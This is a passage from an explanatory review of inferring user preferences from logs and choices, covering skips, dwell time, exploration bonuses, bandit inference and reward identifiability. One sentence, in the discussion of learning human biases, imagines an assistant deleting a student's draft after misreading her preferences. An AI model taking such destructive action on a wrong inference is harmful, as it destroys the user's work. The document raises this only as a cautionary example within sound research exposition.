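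Free exploration therefore produces less of the movement that makes the pointer informative. In free viewing, people also moved the pointer less as a visit went on, from 36% of the first five seconds to 18% of the last five. Milisavljevic and colleagues left pauses out of their main analysis because a still pointer generally means nobody is using the mouse. The experiment also differed from ordinary feed browsing, since the links didn't work and people used a chin rest.

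### Phones have no pointer

Phones have no mouse pointer, so the nearest substitute is time in view, which is how long an item is on the screen. In *Towards Better Measurement of Attention and Satisfaction in Mobile Search* (2014), Lagun, Hsieh and colleagues compared time in view with eye tracking for 24 people searching on a phone. Three or four results were usually visible at once, so the researchers gave more weight to results that filled more of the screen. With this weighting, the correlation between time in view and time spent looking at a result was 0.57 when measured in seconds and 0.69 when measured as a share of the time on all results. Using shares probably helps because it removes differences in how fast people read.

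Nearly 70% of people's gaze fell on the top half of the screen, so a system could improve the estimate by giving less weight to items near the bottom. Scrolling also biases the estimate, because people scrolled in short movements that kept the second and third results in view for a larger share of the time than the first.

Time in view was a poor guide to satisfaction. Some result pages included a panel of facts about the subject of the search. The panel stayed in view for an average of 5.4 seconds when it didn't contain the answer and 4.0 seconds when it did. People may have read the whole panel before realising that it wouldn't help. Their next actions were more informative, because they scrolled further and spent a larger share of their time on the results below the panel when it was unhelpful. In a feed, however, people scroll past items they enjoyed as well as ones they didn't.

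## Is a skipped item a rejected item?

Most items a recommender shows get no visible reaction. In *From Preference into Decision Making*, Zhao, Willemsen and colleagues (2019) studied a year of logs from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. The site displayed films 45 million times to 22,000 people, who responded with a click, a high rating or an addition to their wishlist only 1.16 million times. If a system could count the other 97% as rejections, it would have nearly forty times as much data, and the added data would show what people don't want. But the woman who scrolled past the pension article in under a second may not have read its headline, and she might have ignored it even if she was worried about her pension.

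### Why people pass things over

In an earlier study, *Interpreting user inaction in recommender systems* (2018), the same researchers surveyed users of a live film recommender about why they had ignored its suggestions. The shares in this table come from *Recommendation systems*, an IntoTheMinds blog post about the study. The last column lists evidence that a log could contain for each reason.

| Reason for ignoring the film | Share | Possible evidence in a log |
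|---|---|---|
| Did not notice it | 38.6% | Little or no time on the screen |
| Not the right time | 18.2% | Watching it another day |
| Had already watched it | 14.6% | An earlier viewing or rating on the same site |
| Other films looked better | 9.5% | A choice from the same page |
| Wanted to find out more later | 6.9% | A later visit to its page |
| Would not enjoy it | 5.8% | Pressing "not interested", which few people do |
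| Had already decided to watch it | 5.8% | The film's presence on a wishlist |

In about one case in seventeen, people said they skipped a film because they expected not to enjoy it. Even among films they had noticed, fewer than one in ten were skipped for this reason. These figures rely on people's own accounts, and they may not remember their reasons well. A film also takes two hours, so "not the right time" is probably a more common reason for skipping a film than for skipping a photograph.

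Some of these reasons justify dropping an item, while others make it well worth showing again, according to one of the researchers' summary of the study in the *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023). The summary also describes an experiment that made it easier to tell which films people had considered. The page listed only titles, and a film's poster and details appeared when someone hovered over its title. The log therefore recorded which films people had inspected, but people had to do more work to see the information.

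The survey covers only films that people ignored. People also open things and leave early, which a log records clearly, but without the reason. And they skip things they no longer need. If the woman hired a tiler by phone in the afternoon, she might skip every article that evening about finding one, and the log wouldn't show the call.

### Training on ignored items

Zhao and colleagues tested a model that learned to treat ignored films as rejected. The usual alternative is to treat films picked at random from the whole catalogue as rejected. The researchers scored each model by how high it ranked films that people later acted on.

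A model that predicted the reaction to each film separately scored 0.104 when trained with random films but only 0.0006 when trained with ignored ones, which means it learned almost nothing in the second case. This is probably because the site mostly displays films it already predicts a person will like. A model trained only on those films learns little about the rest of the 60,000 in the catalogue.

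A model trained to rank the film someone chose above another film did about equally well whether the other film was random (0.106) or one she had ignored (0.114). This training assumes only that she preferred the film she chose, not that she disliked the other. Ignored films were most useful for refining a shortlist. When one model picked 24 candidates and a second, trained on ignored films, reordered them, the score rose from 0.119 to 0.140.

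### Learning without negative labels

*Modeling Dynamic Missingness of Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) describes missing feedback as a mixture of negative and unknown feedback. Learning from such data, where some items are labelled positive and the rest are unlabelled, is called positive-unlabelled learning. One common method counts every unlabelled item as negative, then subtracts the error this causes. It estimates that error from the labelled items and an assumed overall share of positives.

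These methods usually assume that every unlabelled item is equally likely to be a hidden positive. Wang and colleagues, whose work on copied AI answers came up earlier, point out that this fails when people copy some kinds of answer more readily than others. Their method, ImplicitRM, treats a copy as a product:

copy = liking × readiness to act

Each term is either 0 or 1, and a person copies an answer only when both are 1. Every answer therefore belongs to one of four groups, and the log identifies only the copied group. Suppose a person has a 0.7 chance of liking an answer. This table gives the probability of each group when her chance of being ready to act is 0.2, as it might be for conversation, and 0.9, as it might be for facts she needs in a document.

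| Group | Copied? | Readiness 0.2 | Readiness 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it, ready to act | Yes | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Likes it, not ready to act | No | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Dislikes it, ready to act | No | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Dislikes it, not ready to act | No | 0.24 | 0.03 |

If r is the chance of liking and a is the chance of being ready to act, the probability that she likes an answer she didn't copy is

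r(1 − a) / (1 − ra)

With a readiness of 0.2, the probability that she liked the answer, given that she didn't copy it, is 0.56 / 0.86 = 0.65, barely below the prior of 0.7. With a readiness of 0.9, it is 0.07 / 0.37 = 0.19, so not copying is good evidence that she disliked the answer.

ImplicitRM has to estimate both chances from the log. It works as follows:

1. A language model converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers.
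2. Two small neural networks use those numbers to estimate the chance of liking and the chance of being ready to act.
3. The method uses these estimates to calculate how likely each uncopied answer is to belong to each of the three uncopied groups.
4. Both networks train on the results. An uncopied answer with a 0.65 chance of being liked counts as 65% liked and 35% disliked.
5. The method repeats steps 2 to 4 with the updated networks, and the liking network eventually becomes the reward model.

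Wang and colleagues proved that if the group probabilities are correct, this training is unbiased, meaning that its objective is on average the same as that of training on people's true likes and dislikes.

The two probabilities are hard to estimate, however, because the copy rate gives only their product. A copy rate of 0.14 could come from a liking of 0.7 and a readiness of 0.2, or the reverse, just as one click rate can fit many combinations of examination and relevance. The two networks also have the same inputs and design, so swapping their roles would not change the fit to the copies. Something besides the copies must therefore determine which network measures liking.

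### How well does ImplicitRM work?

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of rated AI answers. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

| Dataset | Counting uncopied answers as disliked | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

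Most of the improvement came from no longer counting every uncopied answer as disliked, a change the best rivals also made. ImplicitRM added another 0.03 to 0.05, though a rival had a smaller average error on the first two datasets. The problem also shrinks as people react more often. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the simplest approach fell from about 0.65 when a tenth of liked answers were copied to 0.10 when nine-tenths were.

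Wang and colleagues simulated the copies in these tests instead of recording real ones. They split the ratings at the median into likes and dislikes, then made the simulated user always ready to act on a liked answer and 50% likely to be ready to act on a disliked one. Finally, they adjusted the share of likes that produced a copy by hiding or revealing some at random.

In the simulation, readiness depended on whether the user liked the answer, which is quite different from people copying facts but not conversation. It also conflicts with the method's assumption that the two are independent for any given answer. The results are good evidence that ImplicitRM copes with missing likes, but much weaker evidence that it can correct for differences between kinds of answer.

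The method also counts every copied answer as approved, but people sometimes copy an answer to check it elsewhere or to show a colleague what the AI model got wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that positive feedback can be mistaken, such as through misclicks, and leave the problem to future work.

They also used the reward models to train a small language model, Qwen2.5 7B, to respond safely to harmful requests. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, the language model's safety score was 0.84 with the simplest reward model, 0.91 with the best competing one and 0.93 with ImplicitRM. Better reward estimates therefore helped in training, although the labels measured how harmful an answer was, not whether a user liked it.

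### Skips in music and short video

Music and short videos usually play automatically and continue unless the person acts. IntoTheMinds reports that Spotify researchers grouped listeners of Discover Weekly, a personalised playlist, by what they did with its recommendations, and the largest group didn't interact with them at all. A song may play to the end because nobody is in the room to skip it. Someone who is trying to work may also skip a song she loves because it is loud.

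Short-video logs are richer. In *KuaiRecV2*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) released 484 million records from 124,000 users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou, an average of about 130 per person per day. Each record has labels for behaviour such as a short view, a complete view, a like, a comment or a press of the "hate" button.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Modeling Passive-Negative Feedback for Short-video Sequential Recommendation*, measured how common skips are on Kuaishou and WeChat's video service. They counted a view of under three seconds as a skip and a view of more than half the video as positive. Of the views that met either definition, 29% were skips on Kuaishou and 35% on WeChat. On Kuaishou, explicit complaints such as "not interested" were far rarer than skips.

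Skipped videos were more likely than randomly chosen ones to belong to the same detailed categories as videos the person watched around the same time. Pan and colleagues infer that the recommender had found the right general interest but got some particular aspect wrong, or that the person had seen enough similar videos. Another possible explanation is that the recommender chose both the watched and the skipped videos, so they would probably resemble each other whatever the person thought of them. Either way, if the woman skipped a third photo of a tiled kitchen, that wouldn't mean she had no interest in kitchens.

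This mistake made recommendations worse in the experiments, which measured how often a model ranked a video someone watched above one they didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Kuaishou | WeChat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model (SASRec) | 0.583 | 0.645 |
| The same, with skips added as negatives | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Best existing model by this measure | 0.611 | 0.650 |
| Pan and colleagues' model (SINE) | 0.636 | 0.661 |

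SINE models a person as having several narrower interests, perhaps in a topic, a creator or a style of music. For each video she watched, it finds the interest that best separates that video from the ones she had recently skipped. A skip can then lower the model's estimate for one aspect of a video without counting against the rest. Removing this part lowered the scores to 0.572 and 0.608. But the test measures how well a model predicts watching, so it can't show whether people had rejected the videos they skipped.

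### Opening an item and leaving early

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, studied clicks that people come to regret. They surveyed 2,879 readers of a Chinese website for software developers, and 59% said they felt frustrated or felt they had wasted their time when they spent a while on an item and then realised it didn't interest them. Zou and colleagues call this unwanted engagement "tolerance", and argue that recommenders wrongly record it as success.

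Researchers tested two alternatives on a Chinese video platform that had previously counted every click as positive. In both, a click counted as fully positive only if the person watched a larger share of the video than her average. One version treated all other clicks as negatives, and the other treated them as weak positives, with less weight the further the viewing fell below her average. Each version ran for a week on two separate groups of 80,000 people.

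| Treatment of short views | Change in people returning the next day | Change in total time on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, group 1 | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Negative, group 2 | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weak positive, group 3 | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weak positive, group 4 | +0.58% | −1.77% |

The daily figures for returning ranged from −1.8% to +2.7%, so none of these groups gives clear evidence by itself. Together they are more convincing, since the figure was positive on 21 of the 28 days. The difference between the treatments is too small, compared with the daily variation, to show which is better.

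The label also probably doesn't identify regret. Many of a person's views will fall below her average even if she enjoys everything she watches, and the label isn't adjusted for long videos. Zou and colleagues found that people on the shopping site Taobao who often clicked without buying or saving anything were more likely to click less the following week. This may just be because anyone who clicks unusually often one week is likely to click less the next.

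### Pinterest's shallow closeups

Pinterest uses a much stricter definition of an early exit. People browse a grid of images called Pins, and opening one for a larger view is called a closeup. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, define a shallow closeup as one that the person leaves almost immediately, without taking a further action such as saving or downloading. Closeups of under a second were much less likely than longer ones to lead to such actions, and more likely to end the session. Shallow closeups are about as common as saves, so there are plenty of examples to learn from.

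The researchers added a prediction of shallow closeups to the model that ranks Pinterest's home feed. The model scores each Pin by adding up the predicted chances of various reactions, each multiplied by a weight. Shallow closeups have a negative weight, so a Pin that people are likely to open and abandon moves down the feed.

They first used a one-second threshold for everyone. The home feed's overall figures improved, but engagement and return rates worsened among less active users. This was probably because the threshold penalised some Pins that these users had looked at long enough to suggest interest. For the most active users, the chance of a later action rose sharply when a closeup lasted about one second, but for others it rose at around half a second.

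The second version used a threshold of one second for the most active users and half a second for everyone else. In a month-long test, sessions with at least one meaningful action rose by 0.16%, sessions without one fell by 0.40%, and people hid or reported fewer Pins. Return rates improved for both groups. Pinterest had also retuned the weight on shallow closeups, so the new thresholds may not account for all of these changes.

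The best threshold also depended on the part of the site. People generally look for longer among the related Pins below a closeup, and Pinterest used a two-second threshold there. But these thresholds divide people into only two broad groups, and a quick reader may still take in a photo in less time than her group's threshold.

### Searches that end without a click

Someone who searches for the height of a mountain may read it on the results page and leave without clicking. Search researchers call this good abandonment, because the person found what they wanted. A system that treated every unclicked result as a failure would penalise the result that answered the question.

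Suppose, with invented numbers, that a results page answers the question for 60% of the people who see it. Of those people, 90% leave without clicking, compared with 30% of the others. The probability that a person who left without clicking had found the answer is

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.66 = 0.82

For a question that the page answers for only 10% of people, such as how to choose a pension, the same calculation gives 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.25. Leaving without a click is evidence of success in both cases, but in the pension case the person has probably still not found the answer, because the page so rarely contains it. A developer therefore has to estimate how often the page answers the question by itself.

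What the person does next can help explain a skip. If she rewords her query, she probably didn't find the answer. People in the phone study also scrolled further when the panel of facts was unhelpful. Leaving altogether is harder to interpret, because she may be satisfied or may have given up.

A feed can also satisfy someone without a click. If the pension article's headline had been "State pension age to stay at 67", the woman could have learned all she wanted from it as she scrolled past. The log would show a skip, just as it would if she had no interest in pensions.

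## Can preferences be learned from someone who is still exploring?

People sometimes open things to find out whether they like them. Someone who reads an AI answer about lime plaster may not yet know whether she wants it on her walls. An option can have extra appeal because trying it teaches the person something, and researchers call this extra appeal an exploration bonus. A system that ignores this bonus will count interest that comes from curiosity as evidence of liking.

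### Choosing in order to learn

Exploration bonuses are hard to measure in everyday choices because people return to things they enjoy, so they usually know most about the options they like best. In 2014 Wilson and colleagues published the Horizon Task, an experiment that separates how much people know about an option from how much they like it. Students played 320 short games, each with two slot machines that paid between 1 and 100 points. One machine was always better on average. The computer dictated the first four plays, so that in some games a student saw one result from one machine and three from the other. She then chose freely, either once or six times, and knew in advance how many choices she would get.

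Learning about the less familiar machine is useless if the game is about to end, but with six choices left, a student could use what she learned five more times. Wilson and colleagues therefore compared the first free choice in short and long games. In long games, students chose the less familiar machine half the time when its average so far was 8 points lower. This bonus for the less familiar machine was larger in long games than in short ones for 25 of 30 students.

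In long games, 28 of the 30 students also chose more randomly. This can be a sensible way to explore, and *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (2026) notes that choosing partly at random can come close to the best possible performance. But in reward inference, the extra randomness makes every preference look weaker than it is, as a smaller β would, whereas the bonus makes unfamiliar options look better than they are.

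The students' average bonus was larger than optimal, so an observer who assumed ideal exploration would have corrected too little for it. The bonus also depends on the circumstances. In a related experiment, 30 students chose between a wheel of fortune with all its prizes visible and one with four prizes hidden. They chose the wheel with hidden prizes 38% of the time when they had one spin and 56% when they had five. With five spins, the bonus for hidden prizes shrank as the prizes became more variable.

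Gong, Boorman and colleagues (2026), in *Individual curiosity modulates exploration in sequential book selection*, found similar behaviour in readers. They analysed 2.1 million book ratings by 35,478 Amazon customers and ran an experiment in which 245 people picked 15 book summaries to read from a grid of 225. In both, people who had enjoyed a book tended to choose a similar one next. A model built on this tendency predicted choices better when the researchers added a bonus for books unlike those the person had already read. Its score, where 0 is no better than chance, rose from 0.116 to 0.165 in the experiment and from 0.015 to 0.107 on Amazon.

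The experiment is better evidence than the larger gain on Amazon. Nobody knows which books the customers considered, so Gong and colleagues compared each chosen book with an imaginary one that had average features. An average book probably resembles a person's past reading more than most real books do, so a bonus for unfamiliar books could improve the predictions even if the customers weren't curious.

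Curiosity also varies between people. In the experiment, the bonus was larger for people whose questionnaire answers showed they enjoyed learning new things. In an earlier study of Wikipedia, 149 people browsed freely for 15 minutes a day over three weeks. Some, known as hunters, moved among closely linked articles, while others, known as busybodies, collected loosely connected ones. Hunters tended to find gaps in their knowledge uncomfortable. A hunter who reads ten articles about plaster may want an answer to a question and lose interest once she has it.

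Zhou, Patankar and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural styles of curiosity in global Wikipedia mobile app readership*, found both styles among 482,760 users of Wikipedia's app, along with signs of a third, the dancer, who leaps between fields that are usually separate. They compared the networks of links between the articles each person read, using a distance from 0 to 1. App users' networks were about 0.3 from those of people in the earlier study and at least 0.7 from those of people playing a game in which they had to reach a particular article, so free browsing looks different from directed search. But the network of a simulated reader who moved at random, favouring popular pages, was also about 0.3 from those of the app users, so the shape of a browsing history is weak evidence of what someone was curious about.

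### How a bonus can reverse a preference

Suppose a woman uses a film site and has watched a lot of genre A but little of genre B. She expects a film to be worth 5.0 to her if it belongs to A and 4.0 if it belongs to B. Trying B would teach her more, so its exploration bonus is 3.0, compared with 0.5 for A. The total appeal is 5.5 for A and 7.0 for B. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the probability that she chooses B is

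1 / (1 + exp(5.5 − 7.0)) = 0.82

A system that ignores the bonuses infers from her choices that B is better by ln(0.82 / 0.18) = 1.5, when she actually expects B to be worse by 1.0. More choices of the same kind would increase its confidence in the wrong answer.

The bonuses should shrink as she watches more films. This table shows what happens if her opinions of the two genres stay the same.

| Stage | Bonus for A | Bonus for B | Chance of choosing B | Inferred advantage of B |
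|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 3.0 | 82% | 1.5 |
| Middle | 0.25 | 1.5 | 56% | 0.25 |
| Late | 0 | 0 | 27% | −1.0 |

If she makes the same number of choices at each stage, she picks B 55% of the time overall, and the system still concludes that B is slightly better. The trend is a better guide than the total here, because her interest in B falls steadily. But her share of B choices could also fall because she liked B at first and grew tired of it, or found it worse than she expected.

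Her opinions may also be wrong. She expects a 4.0 from B after watching a handful of films, and she might enjoy B more than A if she found the right ones. Even a system that corrected perfectly for the bonuses would learn only what she currently believes about her tastes.

### What giving up on an option reveals

Mathematicians study this kind of learning with a problem called the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A learner repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms. Each arm gives a random reward with a fixed average that she doesn't know. Her regret is the total reward she can expect to lose by not choosing the best arm every time. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of choices she makes, so her average loss per choice shrinks towards zero.

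In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) asked whether an observer can work out what each arm is worth from the learner's choices, without seeing her rewards. Someone who always chose the best arm would show only that the others were worse. A learner can also reveal how much worse they are, because she gives up quickly on a terrible arm and slowly on one that is nearly as good as the best.

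One of the learners they studied follows these steps:

1. She tries each remaining arm once per round.
2. She keeps an average reward for each arm, with a margin of error that shrinks as she tries it more.
3. She drops an arm when its average falls below the best by more than twice the margin.

When she drops an arm, the gap between it and the best must be about twice the margin. The observer can calculate the margin, because it depends only on how many times she has tried each arm. For a learner who plans to make 10,000 choices, a standard version of the formula gives a margin of

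√(2 × ln(10,000) / n)

after n tries of each arm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, dropping an arm after 100 tries implies a gap of about 0.86, and dropping it after 400 tries implies a gap of about 0.43.

Guo and colleagues proved that no observer can in general make the error shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of times the learner tries the worse arm. This limit applies even to an observer who sees the rewards. Their method comes close to it. With two arms, the method's error is roughly proportional to √(gap / regret), so for the same gap, four times the regret makes the estimate about twice as accurate. More regret helps because it means the learner tried the worse arm more often.

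The observer has to know the learner's rule, though. Suppose a learner tries arms at random for a fixed period and then sticks with the best. Her regret per choice still shrinks towards zero, but the time she stops exploring doesn't depend on the size of the gaps, so an observer can see only which arm she settles on. Guo and colleagues also showed that counting how often a learner tries each arm isn't enough to recover the gaps, even if she explores efficiently.

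People don't follow the elimination rule with these margins. Under the formula above, a viewer who gave up on a genre after four films would have found it 4.3 worse than the best, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. An observer who knows the rule but not the width of the margins can still recover relative gaps, such as one genre being twice as far behind the best as another. But Guo and colleagues tested their methods on simulated learners, and they leave for future work learners who randomise, as people do.

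### When the learning rule is unknown

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer while knowing less about how someone learns. Their example is a person who tries several film genres before deciding that she enjoys thrillers most.

An observer who assumes only that a person's average regret shrinks towards zero can easily find a good option by guessing that the best one is whatever she chose last. She makes serious mistakes less and less often, so the observer does too. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses exceeds her own regret by at most 1.

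A learner's choices may not show how strong her preferences are. To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a learner who makes the same choice every time. Suppose a woman only ever watches thrillers. She has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 to her and other genres are worth 0, or if she would enjoy every genre equally. Her choices are the same in both cases, so any estimate of the rewards must be badly wrong in at least one of them, however long the observer watches.

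Guo and colleagues could recover the reward gaps between options because their observer knew the rule the learner followed. In their elimination method, the learner must keep trying an option until she has enough evidence against it. When the rule is unknown, a person who never watches comedies might dislike them, might not be curious, or might have started with thrillers and been happy with those.

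The observer can learn more about the person's preferences if she converges to Boltzmann choice. In this model, her opinions become accurate over time, and at each moment she chooses with Boltzmann probabilities based on her current opinions. She never settles on one option, so the observer can infer how much worse the others are from how often she picks them. Suppose β is 1 and she eventually chooses thrillers 67% of the time, comedies 24% and documentaries 9%. Comedies are then worth about 1 less to her than thrillers, and documentaries about 1 less than comedies.

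The method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse counts her choices so far, takes the logarithm of each option's share, and divides by β. Its error has two sources:

- The counts vary by chance.
- The counts include choices she made before she knew what she liked.

Both matter less as she makes more choices. If the total error in her opinions grows with the square root of the number of choices, the average error in the inferred rewards shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 divided by that square root.

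This can still be slow. In the genre example, suppose the woman makes 100 choices with the full exploration bonuses, then loses them completely. She would have to make about 140 more choices before the counts favoured A at all, and about 2,600 before the inferred gap came within 0.1 of the true one. Few people choose that many films in a lifetime, though a feed might collect that many clicks in a year.

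The observer also has to know β, since assuming a β twice the true one halves every inferred gap between the options' values. The person must have tried every option at least once, and any exploration bonus must fade, because the observer couldn't distinguish a permanent bonus from liking. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the model is unrealistic about people's limits, because perfect Boltzmann choice would require perfect estimates of each option's value. They also warn that knowing only the best option may be of little practical use. For example, an assistant that has learned only that a woman likes lime plaster best can't tell whether she would mind a cheaper substitute.

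### Helping someone who is still learning

An AI assistant can influence what a person tries as well as observe her choices. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this as a game in which, each round, a person asks for one of several options and the assistant decides which one she gets. Only she sees the reward, so the assistant has to infer it from her later requests.

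Chan and colleagues simulated people with five learning strategies. They first compared how well two observers could infer the rewards of four options from five of a person's choices. One observer knew the person's strategy, while the other assumed that she already knew what she wanted and occasionally made mistakes. For three of the five strategies, the second observer ended up with a worse estimate of the rewards than if it had ignored her choices.

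They then trained assistants for games of 50 rounds, in which each option gave a reward of 0 or 1. The table shows how much each assistant changed the total reward compared with leaving the person alone.

| How the simulated person chose | Assistant knew her strategy | Assistant assumed she usually picked the best option so far | Assistant assumed she already knew what she wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
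| Usually picked the best so far | 2.13 | 2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeated a choice that paid, otherwise switched | 3.75 | 0.94 | −1.97 |
| Picked each option as often as it seemed likely to be best | 0.60 | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Favoured uncertain options, with some randomness | 2.43 | 1.76 | 1.28 |
| Learned almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

An assistant that assumed the learner already knew her preferences did harm under four of the five learning strategies. An assistant with the correct model of how the person learns helped everyone except the near-optimal learner, who had little room to improve. A rough model was often good enough, since an assistant that assumed the person usually picks the best option so far helped all four of the weaker learners. But other wrong models could do harm, and the learner who actually did usually pick the best option so far was worse off with each of the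 other assistants.

Good learners were not always the easiest to help. Repeating a choice that was rewarded and switching after one that wasn't is a poor strategy for someone on her own, because she keeps abandoning good options after bad luck. But with an assistant that understood her strategy, her regret was only 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner, because each request showed the assistant whether the last option gave a reward. So a person who reacts clearly to her results can be easier to help than one who explores cleverly but whose predictable choices reveal little about them.

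Chan and colleagues also proved that a naive assistant can leave a learner stuck with a worse option. Suppose she always picks whatever has seemed best so far, and the assistant always gives her the option she has requested most. If both settle on a familiar option before she has properly tried a better one, neither will ever try the better one again. A feed that shows people more of what they have clicked most could have a similar effect. In a version where the assistant could act before the learner did, the trained assistant avoided this problem. It first tried options on her behalf, then watched what she chose, and finally used what it had inferred.

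These results come entirely from simulated people choosing among four options that never changed. They show how a wrong model of learning can do harm, but not which model fits a real person.

### Separating what people want from how they choose

Exploration is one reason people's choices can differ from what they want. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) deals with two others, ignorance and inconsistency. A person might skip a useful article because she mistakes it for an advertisement. Or she might plan to spend the evening reading about pensions but read gossip instead when it appears, because people tend to give extra weight to immediate rewards.

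Evans and colleagues infer a person's biases and preferences together, comparing several combinations of the two to find which best explains her behaviour. Suppose a woman gives in to gossip every evening. A Boltzmann model assumes that mistakes are random, and random mistakes wouldn't keep favouring gossip, so under that model her behaviour is strong evidence that she prefers it. A model that includes temptation also allows for the possibility that she wanted to read about her pension.

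This works only if the true bias is among those the model considers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed what happens without such restrictions. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. The same browsing log therefore fits all of these descriptions:

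- She wants exactly what she does at each moment, and chooses perfectly.
- She wants nothing at all, and just happens to behave this way.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always makes the worst possible choice.

Each description predicts the same behaviour in every situation, so more observation can't rule any of them out.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest description doesn't rule out the strange ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Given a program that reproduces the woman's behaviour, a few extra lines would turn it into any of the three descriptions above. A realistic account, with a set of wants and a separate set of biases, would probably be longer. It would also have an opposite of almost the same length, in which she wants the reverse and plans against her own wants.

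The argument isn't fully formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. It also applies to an observer who assumes nothing about how people choose, but no practical system works that way. Developers can safely assume that people rarely aim for what they hate. The result matters more in subtler cases, such as whether someone keeps opening celebrity stories because she enjoys them or because she finds them hard to resist. In these cases, developers have to assume something about people that they can't confirm from the log.

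In the genre example, the fall from 82% to 27% shows how much of her early interest in B came from the bonus, under the fairly modest assumption that bonuses fade with familiarity and tastes don't change. A developer can't tell from the log whether her tastes stayed the same, but could ask her.

Even an observer who knows how someone chooses needs a reference point for measuring rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one condition, due to van der Laan and colleagues, that makes rewards exactly identifiable. There must be a known way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every situation. If a developer assumes that leaving the feed is always worth zero, but leaving is worth more to someone whose dinner is ready, the system would mistake her hunger for a dislike of the feed.

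### How much does a small error matter?

In the genre example, any error in the assumed difference between the bonuses shifts the inferred preference by the same amount. The bonus for B is 2.5 larger than the bonus for A. An observer who assumes a difference of 2.0 will infer that B is worse by 0.5 instead of 1.0. If the observer assumes a difference below 1.5, they will wrongly infer that B is better. So the assumed difference can be up to 40% too low before the order reverses. If B were worse by only 0.2, an underestimate of just over 8% would reverse it.

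Small errors matter most for things people rarely choose. Suppose a woman deliberately opens a certain kind of item 0.1% of the time, and accidental taps add another 1%. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 that ignores accidents would overestimate the item's reward by about ln(1.1 / 0.1) = 2.4. If she deliberately opened the item half the time, the same accidental taps would barely change the estimate. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' proof, the limit on the error also grows as the rarest choice becomes rarer. A system is therefore likely to be least reliable about the things a person almost never opens, which might include the pension article.

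### Learning the biases from data

Developers could try to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A system that wrongly assumed she was short-sighted might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and in the worst case delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

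Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the way a person plans, then searched for the rewards that would make the network behave as she did. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that a person's planning and rewards can't both be inferred from her behavior without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues tested two versions. In one, the network was first trained on some tasks where the person's rewards were known. The other assumed that her planning was close to optimal. Both also assumed that she plans the same way across similar tasks.

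Tests of these methods used simulated people moving around a grid to reach rewards of different sizes. Some gave in to a small reward on the way to a large one, some over- or underestimated risks, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. However, the neural network was an imprecise planner, which reduced accuracy more than learning the biases improved it. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better overall, even when the system knew the rewards for some tasks.

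In 2019, Shah and colleagues expected their methods to improve with better neural planners, but better planners wouldn't remove the need for assumptions. A developer could learn how people browse when given a known task, such as finding a tile at a certain price, and apply this to free browsing. But people scroll and move the pointer differently when they have no task, so they may plan differently too.

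### Is someone idly browsing a learner?

The bandit theorems describe a person with fixed tastes who chooses among the same options many times, finds out how good each one was, and gradually chooses better. People choosing books fit this description loosely. Gong and colleagues found that readers' ratings rose as they read more, both on Amazon and in the experiment. Successive choices also became more alike, as expected if people were settling on what they enjoy. But this narrowing was much weaker on Amazon, with a standardised effect of 0.009 compared with 0.195 in the experiment, and Amazon's recommendations may have caused some of it.

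Gong and colleagues suggest that exploration may work differently when someone scrolls through an endless feed or follows Wikipedia links out of curiosity. One reason could be that the supply of unfamiliar items never runs out. A person who has watched twenty thrillers has little left to learn about thrillers, but a feed can offer something new every few seconds, so her exploration bonus might never fade. If so, the guarantee for Boltzmann learners would no longer apply.

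A woman who is browsing may not be trying to learn anything. *Boredom and curiosity* interprets scattered Wikipedia browsing as a sign of boredom and connected browsing as a sign of curiosity, whereas Zhou and colleagues treat both as styles of curiosity. This affects what we can infer about her goals. If she jumps from kitchens to a celebrity divorce out of curiosity, she may come back to whatever she enjoyed most. If she is bored, she may just want something different from the last item, and her choices might never settle.

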